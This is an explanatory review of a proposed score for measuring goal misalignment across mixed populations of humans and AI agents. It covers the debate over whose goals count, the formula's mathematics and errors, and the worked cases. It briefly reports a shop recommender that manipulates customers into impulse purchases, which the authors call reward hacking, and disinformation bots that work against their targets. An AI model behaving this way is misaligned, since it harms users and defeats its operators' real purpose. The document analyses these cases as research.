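# Measuring misalignment across populations of humans and AI agents: the model of Kierans, Ghosh, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen

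## Aligned with whom, and on what? The dispute over a single principal

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) define the misalignment score as the chance, from 0 to 1, that two randomly picked members of a mixed population of people and AI systems hold incompatible goals on a given matter. They adapted it from contention, a 2017 measure of how controversial a topic is within a group of people.

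*Alignment* here means how compatible an agent's goals are with those of some stated party or parties. An *agent* is any member of the population, human or AI, so a shopper and a shopping app are both agents. Lawyers and economists use the word more narrowly, for someone who acts on another's behalf. A *principal* is the person or group whose goals an AI system should serve. A chatbot on a bank's website has at least two possible principals, the bank and the customer, and much of the dispute is about what follows when they want different things.

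### What the authors object to

Kierans and colleagues object that most earlier work treats alignment as binary, as the same in every area, and as a relation either to one user or to "humanity".

Their oldest example is the disinformation bots that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, ran on social media. Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen described them in a 2022 conference talk, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. The bots do what their operators want but work against the users they target and against the governments of the United States and Ukraine, though the speakers allowed for "some notable exceptions" among those users and governments. We can't say whether such a bot is aligned until we specify with whom. Answering "humanity" doesn't help, because it includes both the operators and their targets.

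Facebook is a harder case, which Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen took up in a workshop paper of the same title. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that social-media AI is already misaligned with humanity. They answer that it is misaligned with particular people and groups. Russian operatives may benefit from it a lot. Facebook's employees are largely aligned with it on corporate value, but some of them are misaligned with it on social media's effects on their well-being. Americans on the right would call the system misaligned because it subverts free speech, while those on the left would call it misaligned because it amplifies disinformation.

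The employees in this example show that one person and one system can be aligned on one matter and misaligned on another, so no overall verdict on the system can be right even for that one person. Kierans and colleagues therefore ask "on what?" as well as "with whom?", and they tie every score to a *problem area*, a domain such as grocery shopping or taxation. They object to yes-or-no answers for the same reason. A large population contains many pairs, some in conflict and some not, so the proportion in conflict is more informative than a yes or no.

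The complaint does not fit everyone who wrote about alignment before 2022, and the authors name exceptions themselves.

### One stakeholder or many

The main exception is Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They asked where one might draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned", a question Kierans and colleagues quote as a motive for their own work. Critch and Krueger were asking about *prepotent* AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop. They immediately answered that a prepotent system is misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They also explicitly set aside the difficulty of defining alignment with many stakeholders at once.

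Kierans and colleagues have therefore applied a question about extinction to shopping apps and cars, where survival is useless as a threshold. That seems fair, since Critch and Krueger accept that other contexts may call for other thresholds. But the score does not answer the question there either, because the model includes no cut-off above which a population counts as misaligned.

Critch and Krueger's way of counting stakeholders is more relevant to the dispute. In *single/single* delegation, one human stakeholder delegates a task to one AI system. In *multi/multi* delegation, many stakeholders delegate tasks to many systems. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one person, though they write that it is an open research question when this condition holds. Most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with the single/single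 case, but Critch and Krueger doubt that delegation will stay that way. Once one person can delegate to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to build their own systems.

Researchers may not need to solve the many-stakeholder problem in advance, since people might manage it through ordinary politics. As grounds for this optimism, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite a more worrying precedent, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which the trading algorithms of competing firms threw the stock market into sudden disorder. They do not predict which precedent will hold, but recommend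 preparing for the worse one.

Who gets to choose among stakeholders' values is a separate question from how many stakeholders there are. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short piece in the journal *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate. They call for a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In a line that Kierans and colleagues quote, they say that no group of experts, especially technologists, should unilaterally decide which risks count and which values a safe AI should follow. This claim is about authority, and one could accept it without seeing a need for a misalignment score.

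*Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), approaches the question through the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Kolt acknowledges that aligning one AI agent with one person remains an open challenge, but considers it too narrow a goal. A system that reliably serves its user will also serve a malicious user, and even a well-meaning user's system can harm outsiders. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that runs an online business and engages in unfair price discrimination or buys products with an egregious environmental impact. Human agents have long had several principals at once, and the law has tools for this. For instance, a trustee may have a duty to deal impartially with all the beneficiaries of a trust. Some of these tools transfer poorly to AI. A human agent whose principals have conflicting interests can ask them all for consent, but this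 is unworkable for a popular AI system with millions of principals. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count, and notes that even the user's interests are unclear, since users have inconsistent wishes and change their minds.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that a system has no fixed principal, because who the principal is depends on the context. LaCroix sorts the candidates into *shareholders*, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and *stakeholders*, whom the system affects. The groups overlap, and the worst misalignment arises where they do not. The main example is predictive policing. The software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been active more than where crime occurs, and the neighbourhoods that suffer from its errors have the least power to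 correct them. "Human values" cannot settle such conflicts, because the set of values that everybody shares shrinks towards nothing as more people are included, and the few that remain, such as fairness, are too abstract to build into a system. LaCroix concludes that alignment is always partial and relative to some principal, so it is a category mistake to talk of "solving" it.

A research programme called *pluralistic alignment* tries to build systems with this in mind. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) traces the shift from aligning a system with its operators' intentions to newer proposals that give up on a single target. One influential scheme distinguishes three aims: Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers to a contested question, steerable pluralism means letting users point the system towards a chosen perspective,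 and distributional pluralism means matching the spread of the system's answers to the spread of opinion in some population. Pluralistic alignment is attractive partly because the obvious alternative, merging everyone's values into one ranking, runs into well-known impossibility results in social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences. The misalignment score is related to this programme but not part of it, because it measures disagreement and doesn't address how a system should respond to it.

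### The case for a single principal

None of this shows that the single-principal view is mistaken. Its best-known defender is the researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued since 2018 for a deliberately narrow use of the word "alignment". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this narrow sense "intent alignment", which an AI system has if it is trying to do what you want it to do. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is aligned in this sense if the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted.

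The argument for such a narrow definition is that it isolates a technical problem that somebody has to solve whatever society decides about values. Even if a parliament agreed, after long and fair deliberation, on exactly which goals an AI system should pursue, the agreement would be useless unless engineers could make a system try to pursue them. Deciding whose intentions count is a different kind of work, which probably needs different methods and people, and there is little benefit in using one name for both.

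Recent evidence gives this argument some support. Libert and colleagues placed nine leading language models in three simulated jobs, each of which led to a moral dilemma with two defensible choices. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for legal review. The researchers then reworded each scenario five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three jobs. A system that reverses its decision because of phrasing is not reliably aligned with its operator, its user or anyone else. The tests were artificial, with a scripted history and a single yes-or-no decision, and they address only the consistency that a model needs before it can be reliably aligned with anyone. They do not show that the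 operator is the right party to serve once a model has it.

AI companies have had to choose whose instructions their models follow, and OpenAI has published its choice in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 puts "faithfulness to human intent" at the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers who build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. The model therefore has several principals in a fixed order, and this "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. The idea is older than the update, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version philosophically and practically similar to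 the old one. The Spec covers people outside the chain under other headings. Models should minimise harm and attend to the circumstances of those affected, but those people have no authority to instruct the model.

The critics have a reasonable reply to Christiano, though it is weaker than they sometimes suggest. They argue that the technical problem is hard to separate in practice from the question of whose intentions count. LaCroix observes that the standard method of training language models on human ratings tends to align them with average preferences, so the engineering involves a choice about whose views matter. Everyday language also blurs the two. Within a few sentences of the interview, Christiano's definition moves from what "you" want to what "we" want, and the example of failure is a system "working at cross purposes to humanity". The critics also argue that success at the narrow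 task makes some harms worse, because a disinformation bot is more effective when it follows its operator's intentions more faithfully.

Neither point refutes the claim that the technical problem is separate. LaCroix's own framework separates the two, since it allows that a system with excellent performance and full transparency might still serve one group at the expense of another. The critics do show that solving the narrow problem would not be enough, but nothing in Christiano's definition implies that it would be. Much of the dispute is about priorities and who gets to use the word "alignment".

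### What a measure can and cannot add

The score also differs from Christiano's intent alignment, which is a one-way relation in which a system tries to do what a person wants. The score measures only whether two agents' goals are compatible, so an AI system with no interest in serving anybody would count as aligned with a person whose plans it happened not to disturb.

The score describes disagreement. Kierans and colleagues ask where the loyalty of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, should lie when a child wants it to play "Baby Shark" and a parent wants to hear anything else. A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows the limits of the score in this case. Suppose there are three agents (child, parent and assistant), and that playing the song and not playing it are completely incompatible. If the assistant sides with the child, the parent is in conflict with both of them, so two of the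 three pairs conflict and the score is 2/3. If it sides with the parent, the child is in conflict with both of them, and the score is again 2/3. The score therefore cannot be used to decide which side the assistant ought to take.

A description can still be useful for showing that a system which suits one country's preferences conflicts with another's, or that a household that disagrees about music agrees about groceries. Kierans and colleagues also suggest that policymakers might one day require new AI models to reach certain alignment scores. Somebody would then have to choose the population, the problem areas and the pass mark. If the population left out the targets of a disinformation campaign, the campaign's bots would score as perfectly aligned. Such a requirement would therefore depend on deciding whose goals count, a decision Lazar and Nelson do not trust experts to make alone.

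### How the proposal developed

Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen first presented the idea in February 2022, at an AI safety workshop held alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Later that year, they presented a short paper at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It gave the basic formula but had no room for simulations or detailed cases. A longer preprint, with Avijit Ghosh as a fourth author, appeared in June 2024. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) published the conference version, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, in the AAAI proceedings that April, with simulations and two worked cases. They posted a revised preprint in June.

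## From public controversy to a misalignment score

Contention, the starting point for the misalignment score, came out of a puzzle about public controversy. Many scientists insisted there was "no controversy" over climate change, while people on social media were plainly arguing about it. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, answered that whether a topic is controversial depends on the group, so a topic can divide the American public without dividing American scientists.

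### Contention

Contention is the chance that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting stances on a topic. Some people hold no stance, because they haven't heard of the topic or have no view on it, and they conflict with nobody.

Contention is easy to calculate when each person holds at most one stance and every stance excludes the others. If a share p of the population holds one of two stances and a share q holds the other, the chance that two people picked at random hold different stances is 2pq, since either stance can be picked first. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when the population splits evenly. With k stances the maximum is (k − 1)/k, and Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divided by this maximum so that contention would range from 0 to 1 for every topic. On this scale, the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, which Leave won with 51.9%, has a contention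 of 1.00. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted Remain, contention was 0.16.

To compare scientists with the public, Kierans and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys of 2,002 American adults and about 3,700 American members of a large scientific association. The two groups were about equally divided on fracking and offshore drilling. On evolution and climate change, contention was low among the scientists and high among the adults. Evolution was the most extreme case: 98% of the scientists said that humans and other living things had evolved over time, while 31% of the adults said that humans and other living things had existed in their present form since the beginning. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, at most 4% of random pairs of scientists could disagree about evolution, compared with up to 43% of random pairs of adults.

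Including people without a stance can greatly reduce contention. For the 2016 US presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues put contention at 0.89 among those who voted. It fell to 0.31 when they included the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote, counting them as having no stance. The drop is this large because a pair can conflict only if both members voted. Turnout was 58.9%, so the chance that both voted was 0.589 × 0.589, or about 0.35, and 0.89 × 0.35 is about 0.31.

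The same effect probably explains why the first figure was 0.89 and not almost 1, even though the popular vote was close. Hillary Clinton received 48.2% and Donald Trump 46.1%. If voters for other candidates count as having no stance, the rescaled formula gives 4 × 0.482 × 0.461, which is 0.89. The figures 0.89 and 0.31 describe different populations, so neither is the only valid measure of the election's contention.

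Contention also depends on which stances are counted. Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when the researchers counted only Clinton and Trump, but the highest when they included the minor candidates, because the independent Evan McMullin took 21.3% of the vote there.

Contention alone can't distinguish a serious dispute from a trivial one. In 2015 a photograph of a dress went viral because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. An online poll about the dress had a contention of 0.88, about the same as the presidential election. *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, the 2017 conference version of the work by Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, therefore adds a second quantity, *importance*, which is the share of the population that a topic affects. It measures controversy as the product of contention and importance.

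They then tested whether the product of contention and importance could pick out controversial Wikipedia articles, using data that included 1,551 of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, contention alone scored 0.649, the same as an existing method. Multiplying it by importance raised the score only slightly, to 0.660.

### From stances to goals

Kierans and colleagues kept the structure of contention and replaced its terms:

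| Contention | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| person | agent, human or AI |
| topic | problem area |
| stance | goal |
| no stance | null goal, written g0 |
| people who share a stance | goal group |

The change from stances to goals matters because goals are about action. Two people who see a dress differently can still both do what they want, but two agents with incompatible goals cannot both succeed.

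Adding AI systems to the population required no new mathematics, since the formula is the same whatever kind of agent holds a goal. Kierans and colleagues also list varying levels of conflict among their extensions, but this is only partly new. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues had treated conflict as either present or absent, but acknowledged that this makes little sense when stances lie on a spectrum, and suggested values between 0 and 1 as future work. The general formula of Jang and colleagues already included a probability of conflict for each pair of stances, though they concentrated on the case where that probability is always 1.

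The importance weights also have a predecessor, but the change from it is larger. Jang and colleagues gave each topic a single importance for the whole population. In the misalignment score, each agent has its own weight in each problem area, so a shopper can give groceries a lot of weight while the shop's software gives more weight to household goods.

### Building the score

Start with one problem area and n agents. Each agent holds one goal or the null goal, and each pair of goals has a conflict value c between 0 and 1. Two agents with the same goal have a conflict value of 0, and so does any pair in which one agent holds the null goal. The misalignment score for the area is the average of c over all pairs of different agents:

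score for one area = [sum of c(g_i, g_j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j] ÷ n(n − 1)

Here g_i is the goal of agent i. "Ordered" means that Ann with Bob and Bob with Ann count as two pairs. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, because each of the n agents can pair with n − 1 others. Counting each pair once would halve both the sum and the number of pairs, so the average would be the same.

Kierans and colleagues define c as the probability that two goals are incompatible, but they also describe it as a degree of conflict. If c is a probability, the score is the chance that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals, whereas if c is a degree, the score is the average severity of conflict across pairs of agents. Both are calculated the same way, so a score of 0.3 could mean total conflict in 30% of pairs or mild conflict in all of them.

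The next step brings in importance. Each agent i has a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for the area, and the conflict value of each pair is multiplied by the geometric mean of the two weights, √(w_i × w_j). The overall score is then the plain average over all m problem areas:

overall score = (1/m) × [sum over all areas of the average of c(g_i, g_j) × √(w_i × w_j)]

In the appendix to their 2025 preprint, Kierans and colleagues give several reasons for using the geometric mean. It is a middle ground between the two agents, it stays on the same scale as the weights, and it reduces the effect of a conflict that one agent cares about a lot and the other hardly at all. For weights of 1 and 0.04, the ordinary average is 0.52, but the geometric mean is only 0.2. If either weight is 0, the geometric mean is also 0, which fits the model's treatment of an agent with zero weight as having no goal.

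Kierans and colleagues also say that the geometric mean is less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary average. That is true for unusually high weights, but the geometric mean is more sensitive to weights close to zero. A conflict can therefore count for almost nothing if one agent is indifferent, however much the other cares.

The authors use a plain mean to average across areas, mainly because it treats every area equally and leaves the weights to determine which areas matter. It also lets a rise in one area cancel an equal fall in another. An agent's weights don't have to add up to 1, so an agent can care intensely about everything. The authors tried fixing the total of the weights, but found that the scores then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities.

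Once the weights are included, the score is no longer a probability, although the authors still write it as one. If two agents have mutually exclusive goals and weights of 0.25 each, a random draw of two agents is certain to produce a conflicting pair, yet the score is 0.25. The score is also not a weighted average in the usual sense, because the formula never divides by the total weight. If every agent cared half as much about everything, the score would halve even though no one's goals had changed.

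### An example with ten agents

This example is not from the papers. Ten agents, eight villagers and two AI booking assistants, each have a goal for the village hall on Saturday evening. Five want a dance, three want a chess tournament, and two want the hall closed. Suppose each goal completely excludes the others and all the weights are 1.

In 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, one agent wants the dance and the other wants chess. In another 5 × 2 = 10, one wants the dance and the other wants to close the hall, and in 3 × 2 = 6, one wants chess and the other wants to close the hall. In total, 31 of the 45 pairs conflict, so the score is 0.689. The score is the same whichever of the ten agents are the AI assistants.

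Now suppose the five who want the dance still have weights of 1, but the other five care much less and have weights of 0.25. A conflict between someone who wants the dance and anyone who doesn't now counts for √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, and a conflict between someone who wants chess and someone who wants to close the hall counts for 0.25. The total is 7.5 + 5 + 1.5 = 14, and the score falls to 14/45, or 0.311. If the analyst adds a second problem area on which all ten agree, such as repairing the roof, the overall score is the mean of 0.311 and 0, about 0.156.

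For exclusive goals with full weights, Kierans and colleagues give a shortcut that uses only the sizes of the goal groups. They multiply the sizes of the two groups in each pair of goals, add up the products, double the total and divide by n(n − 1). In the first version of the example, this gives 62/90, which is again 0.689.

The shortcut works only if it leaves out the null goal. Suppose the two agents who wanted the hall closed now have no goal for Saturday. Only the 15 pairs of dancers and chess players still conflict, so the score should be 15/45, or 0.333. The version in the AAAI proceedings gives this score because its sum covers only real goals. The June 2025 preprint sums over a set that includes the null goal. Taken literally, its formula counts these two agents as in conflict with everyone else and gives 0.689, which contradicts the paper's rule that a null goal conflicts with nothing.

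### The upper bound

Kierans and colleagues also misstate how high the score can go. They say that with k exclusive goals and agents spread evenly among them, the score stays below (k − 1)/k, which is 0.667 for three goals. The ten agents score 0.689, even though they are spread unevenly. The household from the "Baby Shark" example exceeds the supposed limit by more. Its three agents have two goals and score 2/3, when the limit would be 1/2.

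The bound is correct for contention because the 2017 model draws people *with replacement*, so the same person can be picked twice. Nobody conflicts with themselves, so these repeat draws lower the result. With replacement, the ten agents would score 0.62, which is below 0.667. The misalignment score in the 2025 paper requires two different agents, which removes the repeat draws and multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). For ten agents that factor is 10/9, which raises the score to 0.689, above the bound.

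In the same appendix, Kierans and colleagues derive the correct maximum for n agents in k equal groups:

maximum score = n(k − 1) ÷ k(n − 1)

For nine agents in three equal groups, the maximum is 0.75. For three agents with three different goals, it is 1, as it should be, because every pair conflicts. As n grows, the maximum falls towards (k − 1)/k. Kierans et al. call this limit an upper bound, but every finite population that splits evenly exceeds it, because the maximum approaches the limit from above.

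The mistake probably came from a change in the formula. In the short paper of 2022, Kierans and colleagues divided by n², as the contention model does, and with that denominator no population can exceed (k − 1)/k. The later version divides by n(n − 1) but keeps the old limit. The two denominators differ by a factor of n/(n − 1), which hardly matters for a thousand agents, where it is 1.001, but is 1.5 for three agents, the number in one of the two worked cases.

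Kierans and colleagues also dropped the rescaling that let contention reach 1 for any number of stances. In 2022 they suggested that a ceiling below 1 might be "a feature rather than a bug", because a population with incompatible goals can never be fully aligned. But that is a reason for the score not to reach 0, rather than a reason for it to stay below 1. A better reason to omit the rescaling is that the score remains the share of pairs in conflict. In a large population, that share is about half when people are evenly split between two goals and about four-fifths when they are evenly split among five. Rescaling would give both populations a score of 1.

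### An old index of diversity

When every agent holds a goal, all goals exclude one another and all weights are 1, the misalignment score is the *Gini–Simpson index*, a well-known measure of diversity. The index is 1 minus the sum of the groups' squared shares. For the village hall that is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, the chance that two people drawn with replacement belong to different groups. *Generalized Simpson-diversity* (Gregorius and Gillet, 2008) describes the index as the chance of drawing two individuals of different types without replacement, which gives 0.689. The scikit-bio documentation describes a function for biologists, *skbio.diversity.alpha.simpson*, that computes the index and offers a correction for finite samples.

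The Italian statistician Corrado Gini developed the index in 1912, according to Amstat News (2025), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. The US Census Bureau now uses it to measure how diverse a population is. Österreicher and Casquilho point out in *On the Gini–Simpson Index and Its Generalisation* that researchers in different fields have reinvented it several times.

The link makes the score easier to interpret. Ecologists convert the index into an "effective number of types", the number of equally common types that would give the same index value. In the village hall this is 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.6, so the ten agents are a little less divided than a population split evenly among three goals.

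It also corrects a claim in the 2022 paper. Kierans and colleagues wrote that their formula and the entropy of information theory become "identical" if every agent must hold a goal, but the two still differ. The usual entropy in information theory, Shannon entropy, measures the uncertainty about the goal of one randomly chosen agent. It is the sum of each group's share times the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. The Gini–Simpson index concerns two agents and uses squares instead of logarithms. Both measures are 0 when everyone agrees, and for a given number of goals both peak when the groups are equal, which may be why they look interchangeable.

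The misalignment score and Shannon entropy can even rank populations in opposite orders. If ten agents split 5–5 between two goals, 25 of the 45 pairs conflict, for a score of 0.556. If they split 7–1–1–1 among four goals, 24 pairs conflict, for a score of 0.533. The first population has the higher misalignment score but the lower Shannon entropy, at 1 bit compared with about 1.36. The confusion may come from terminology, since Österreicher and Casquilho note that information theorists call the Gini–Simpson index "quadratic entropy". The 2022 formula, with its n² denominator, is identical to quadratic entropy when everyone holds a goal.

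In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao generalised the index by giving each pair of types its own dissimilarity, so that two species of beetle count as less diverse than a beetle and an oak. This measure is called *Rao's quadratic entropy*. With graded conflict values in place of dissimilarities, it equals the unweighted misalignment score for one problem area, apart from the factor n/(n − 1). The null goal corresponds to a type with a dissimilarity of 0 from every other type.

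Only the conflict values, therefore, distinguish misalignment from diversity of goals. Suppose the villagers find a folding partition that lets the dance and the chess tournament mostly share the hall, and the conflict value between them drops from 1 to 0.2. The ten agents' goals haven't changed, and the diversity of those goals is still 0.689, but the misalignment score falls to 19/45, or about 0.42.

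## What the simulations and worked cases show

Kierans and colleagues tested the score on randomly generated populations and then worked through two cases, a shop's recommender system and a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. They assigned or assumed nearly all the inputs, so the results show how the formula behaves but not how misaligned any real population is.

### Five simulations

In each simulation, Kierans and colleagues created a "world" of agents, problem areas and goals and calculated its misalignment score as they varied the settings. They left out the null goal. The formula alone predicts almost all of their results, though most of the predictions below are not in their paper.

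The first simulation varied the number of areas from one to five. In each area, every agent picked one of three mutually exclusive goals at random. The population grew from 1 agent to 100, with 100 runs at each size. Misalignment scores varied a lot in small populations but settled at about 2/3 in larger ones, however many areas there were. Kierans and colleagues conclude that misalignment becomes more predictable as a population grows.

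The expected score doesn't change with population size, though. Any two agents have a two in three chance of picking different goals, so the expected score is 2/3 whether there are two agents or two million. The spread shrinks as the population grows. Two agents form a single pair, which in one area scores either 0 or 1. It scores 1 in two-thirds of runs, which is above the upper bound that Kierans et al. say this simulation confirms. The standard deviation of the score is about 0.07 for ten agents, who form 45 pairs, and about 0.007 for a hundred agents.

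This predictability also depends on the agents choosing independently, but real people copy each other. Suppose half of a thousand agents follow one leader and half follow another, and each leader picks one of the three goals at random. The score is 0 if the leaders agree and about 0.5 if they don't, so the large population is hardly more predictable than the two leaders.

The second simulation kept four areas and varied the number of goals in each from two to five. The scores settled near 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which is (k − 1)/k for k goals, for the same reason as before. Kierans and colleagues infer that real systems with more competing objectives are likely to be more misaligned. That follows if agents are spread fairly evenly over the goals, as they are when goals are chosen at random, but adding a fifth goal that almost no agents hold would barely change the score.

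Another simulation varied the spread directly. The authors gave a share x of 1,000 agents the first goal and divided the rest evenly among the other goals. For a large population, the score is then:

score = 1 − x² − (1 − x)² ÷ (k − 1)

The score is highest when all the groups are the same size and falls to 0 when everyone holds the first goal. If 90% of agents hold the first goal, the score is 0.18 with two goals and 0.19 with five. Once a large majority agrees, the way the minority divides has little effect on the score.

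To test the importance weights, Kierans and colleagues varied the weight of one goal group in one area from 0 to 1 and kept all other weights at 1. They used two or four goals and one to four areas. The number of agents is 1,000 in their text and 100 in their caption, but the expected scores are the same. They report that a weight of 0 "effectively eliminates misalignment" in that area, which is true only when there are two goals, because every conflict then involves the group with weight 0. With four equal groups, the other three still conflict with each other, and the score falls from about 0.75 to 0.375.

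Between those extremes, the group's conflicts count in proportion to the square root of its weight. The effect on the overall score shrinks as more areas are added. With two goals in each of four areas, complete indifference in one area lowers the overall score only from 0.5 to 0.375.

The last simulation varied the level of conflict, with 120 agents, random weights between 0.25 and 0.75, and one to ten goals per area. Kierans et al. compared nine combinations of conflict values over one to three areas, giving all the goals in an area the same value. Combinations with the same average conflict reached similar scores. For example, one area at 0.5 scored about the same as three areas at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

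This result follows from taking a plain mean, although Kierans and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the model captures the combined effect of conflicts in many domains. The expected score is the average conflict value multiplied by (k − 1)/k and by a factor for the weights, which is about 0.49 if the weights are uniformly distributed. Even ten goals in total conflict would then score only about 0.44. A plain mean also gives the same result for two areas of moderate conflict as for one area of total conflict and one of perfect harmony, which is a serious problem in the vehicle case.

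### A customer, a retailer and its software

The shopping case has three agents: a customer, a large retailer, and the recommender system in the retailer's app. The customer uses the app to reorder groceries quickly, and everyone benefits. Late at night, the same app leads the customer to buy clearance holiday items, which the customer regrets and returns. Kierans and colleagues treat groceries and household goods as two problem areas and assign these goals and weights:

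| Agent | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | convenience at a low price (0.8) | avoid impulse buying (0.6) |
| Retailer | increase net profits (0.9) | move inventory (0.7) |
| Recommender | maximise checkout value (1.0) | maximise checkout value (1.0) |

They also assign a conflict value to each pair of goals. Once weighted by importance, the conflict between the customer and the recommender on household goods is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0), or 0.697. The authors publish only the final scores, but their tables are enough to work out the contribution of each pair:

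| Pair | Groceries: conflict value | Groceries: weighted | Household: conflict value | Household: weighted | Share of household conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.5 | 0.324 | 25% |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.9 | 0.697 | 55% |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.251 | 20% |
| Average (the area's score) | | 0.09 | | 0.42 | |

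The mean of the two areas is 0.26, as in the paper.

The customer and the recommender account for more than half of the household conflict. The retailer is also partly misaligned with its own software, because their goals differ slightly. The recommender succeeds when the customer pays, but if the customer then returns the goods, the retailer has moved no inventory. Kierans and colleagues call this a subtle form of *reward hacking*, in which a system does well on the quantity it maximises but defeats the purpose behind it.

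If the recommender adopted the retailer's goal of moving inventory, its conflict value with the retailer would fall to 0 and its conflict value with the customer would fall to 0.5, the same as the retailer's. The household score would drop from 0.42 to 0.24. With these numbers, a bit less than half of the conflict comes from the software pursuing the wrong target, and the rest is an ordinary conflict between a shop that wants to sell and a customer who doesn't want to buy.

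But the numbers are the authors' own judgements. The authors say the scores match their intuition that the three agents are much more aligned on groceries, which is unsurprising because they gave every grocery pair a conflict value of 0.1. That value looks low for a customer who wants low prices and a retailer that wants higher profits. Changing it to 0.5 for that pair would raise the grocery score from 0.09 to 0.20.

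### A car and a pedestrian

The second case comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose makers use it for a self-driving challenge. In the scenario, a pedestrian appears unexpectedly and the car must make an emergency manoeuvre. The eight problem areas are the kinds of event that the challenge penalises. Kierans and colleagues derived the car's weights from CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's weights. The last column below is not in the paper. It gives the score for one car and one pedestrian if their conflict value is 1 in every area.

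| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
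| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.21 |

The conflict value is the weakest part of this case. Both parties want to avoid all of these events, so Kierans and colleagues give them the same goal in each area. Under the model's rules, two agents with the same goal have a conflict value of 0. The researchers get a different value by assuming that the car and the pedestrian may disagree about *how* to avoid an incident. That makes sense for a collision, where the pedestrian might jump in the direction the car swerves, but it is harder to see what the two would disagree about at a stop sign.

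Kierans and colleagues then simulated 1,000 agents, changing the share that were cars. The score peaks when half are cars and half are pedestrians. At that point only about half of all pairs contain one of each, and the other pairs don't conflict, so the score is about half of 0.21, or 0.11. With a conflict value of 0.5, it would be about 0.05.

Taken alone, the score of 0.11 could suggest that cars and pedestrians are largely aligned, even though the scenario is one in which a car may be about to kill someone. Kierans and colleagues attributed the low scores to the many areas with low weights, and checked this by setting every weight to 1, which raised the peak to about 0.5. They do not treat the low scores as a problem with the measure, although the only area in which a life is at stake scores 0.70 for the original pair and counts for just an eighth of the result.

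Their June 2024 preprint used the ordinary average of the two weights for the same case and left out the conflict value even though both parties held the same goal, which gave a score of 0.254. With the weights in the 2025 paper, that method gives 0.259, while the geometric mean gives 0.21. The largest relative change is for speed, which has a weight of 0.30 for the car and 0.01 for the pedestrian. Its score falls from 0.155 to 0.055. Neither method applies the rule about shared goals, which would make the score 0.

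In that earlier preprint, the authors also pointed out that other collisions and traffic violations endanger passengers and people in other vehicles. The population in the 2025 case includes none of these people. Adding them would probably raise the importance of several areas where the pedestrian's low weight keeps the score down.

### How the choice of areas changes the score

Since every area counts equally, the overall score depends on how the analyst divides the world into areas. If the analyst counted the seven lesser events in the vehicle case as one area, with their average score of 0.14, the overall score for one car and one pedestrian would double from 0.21 to 0.42, even though the situation would be the same.

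The shopping case has the same problem. Adding a third area without any conflict cuts the overall score from 0.26 to 0.17. The new area doesn't have to matter to most of the agents, because the model allows any area that interests at least one of them. Suppose the retailer cares about staff parking and the other two agents don't. The geometric mean is then 0 for every pair, so parking scores 0 and the overall score still falls to 0.17. If a regulator set a maximum overall score, a company could meet it by listing more harmless areas.

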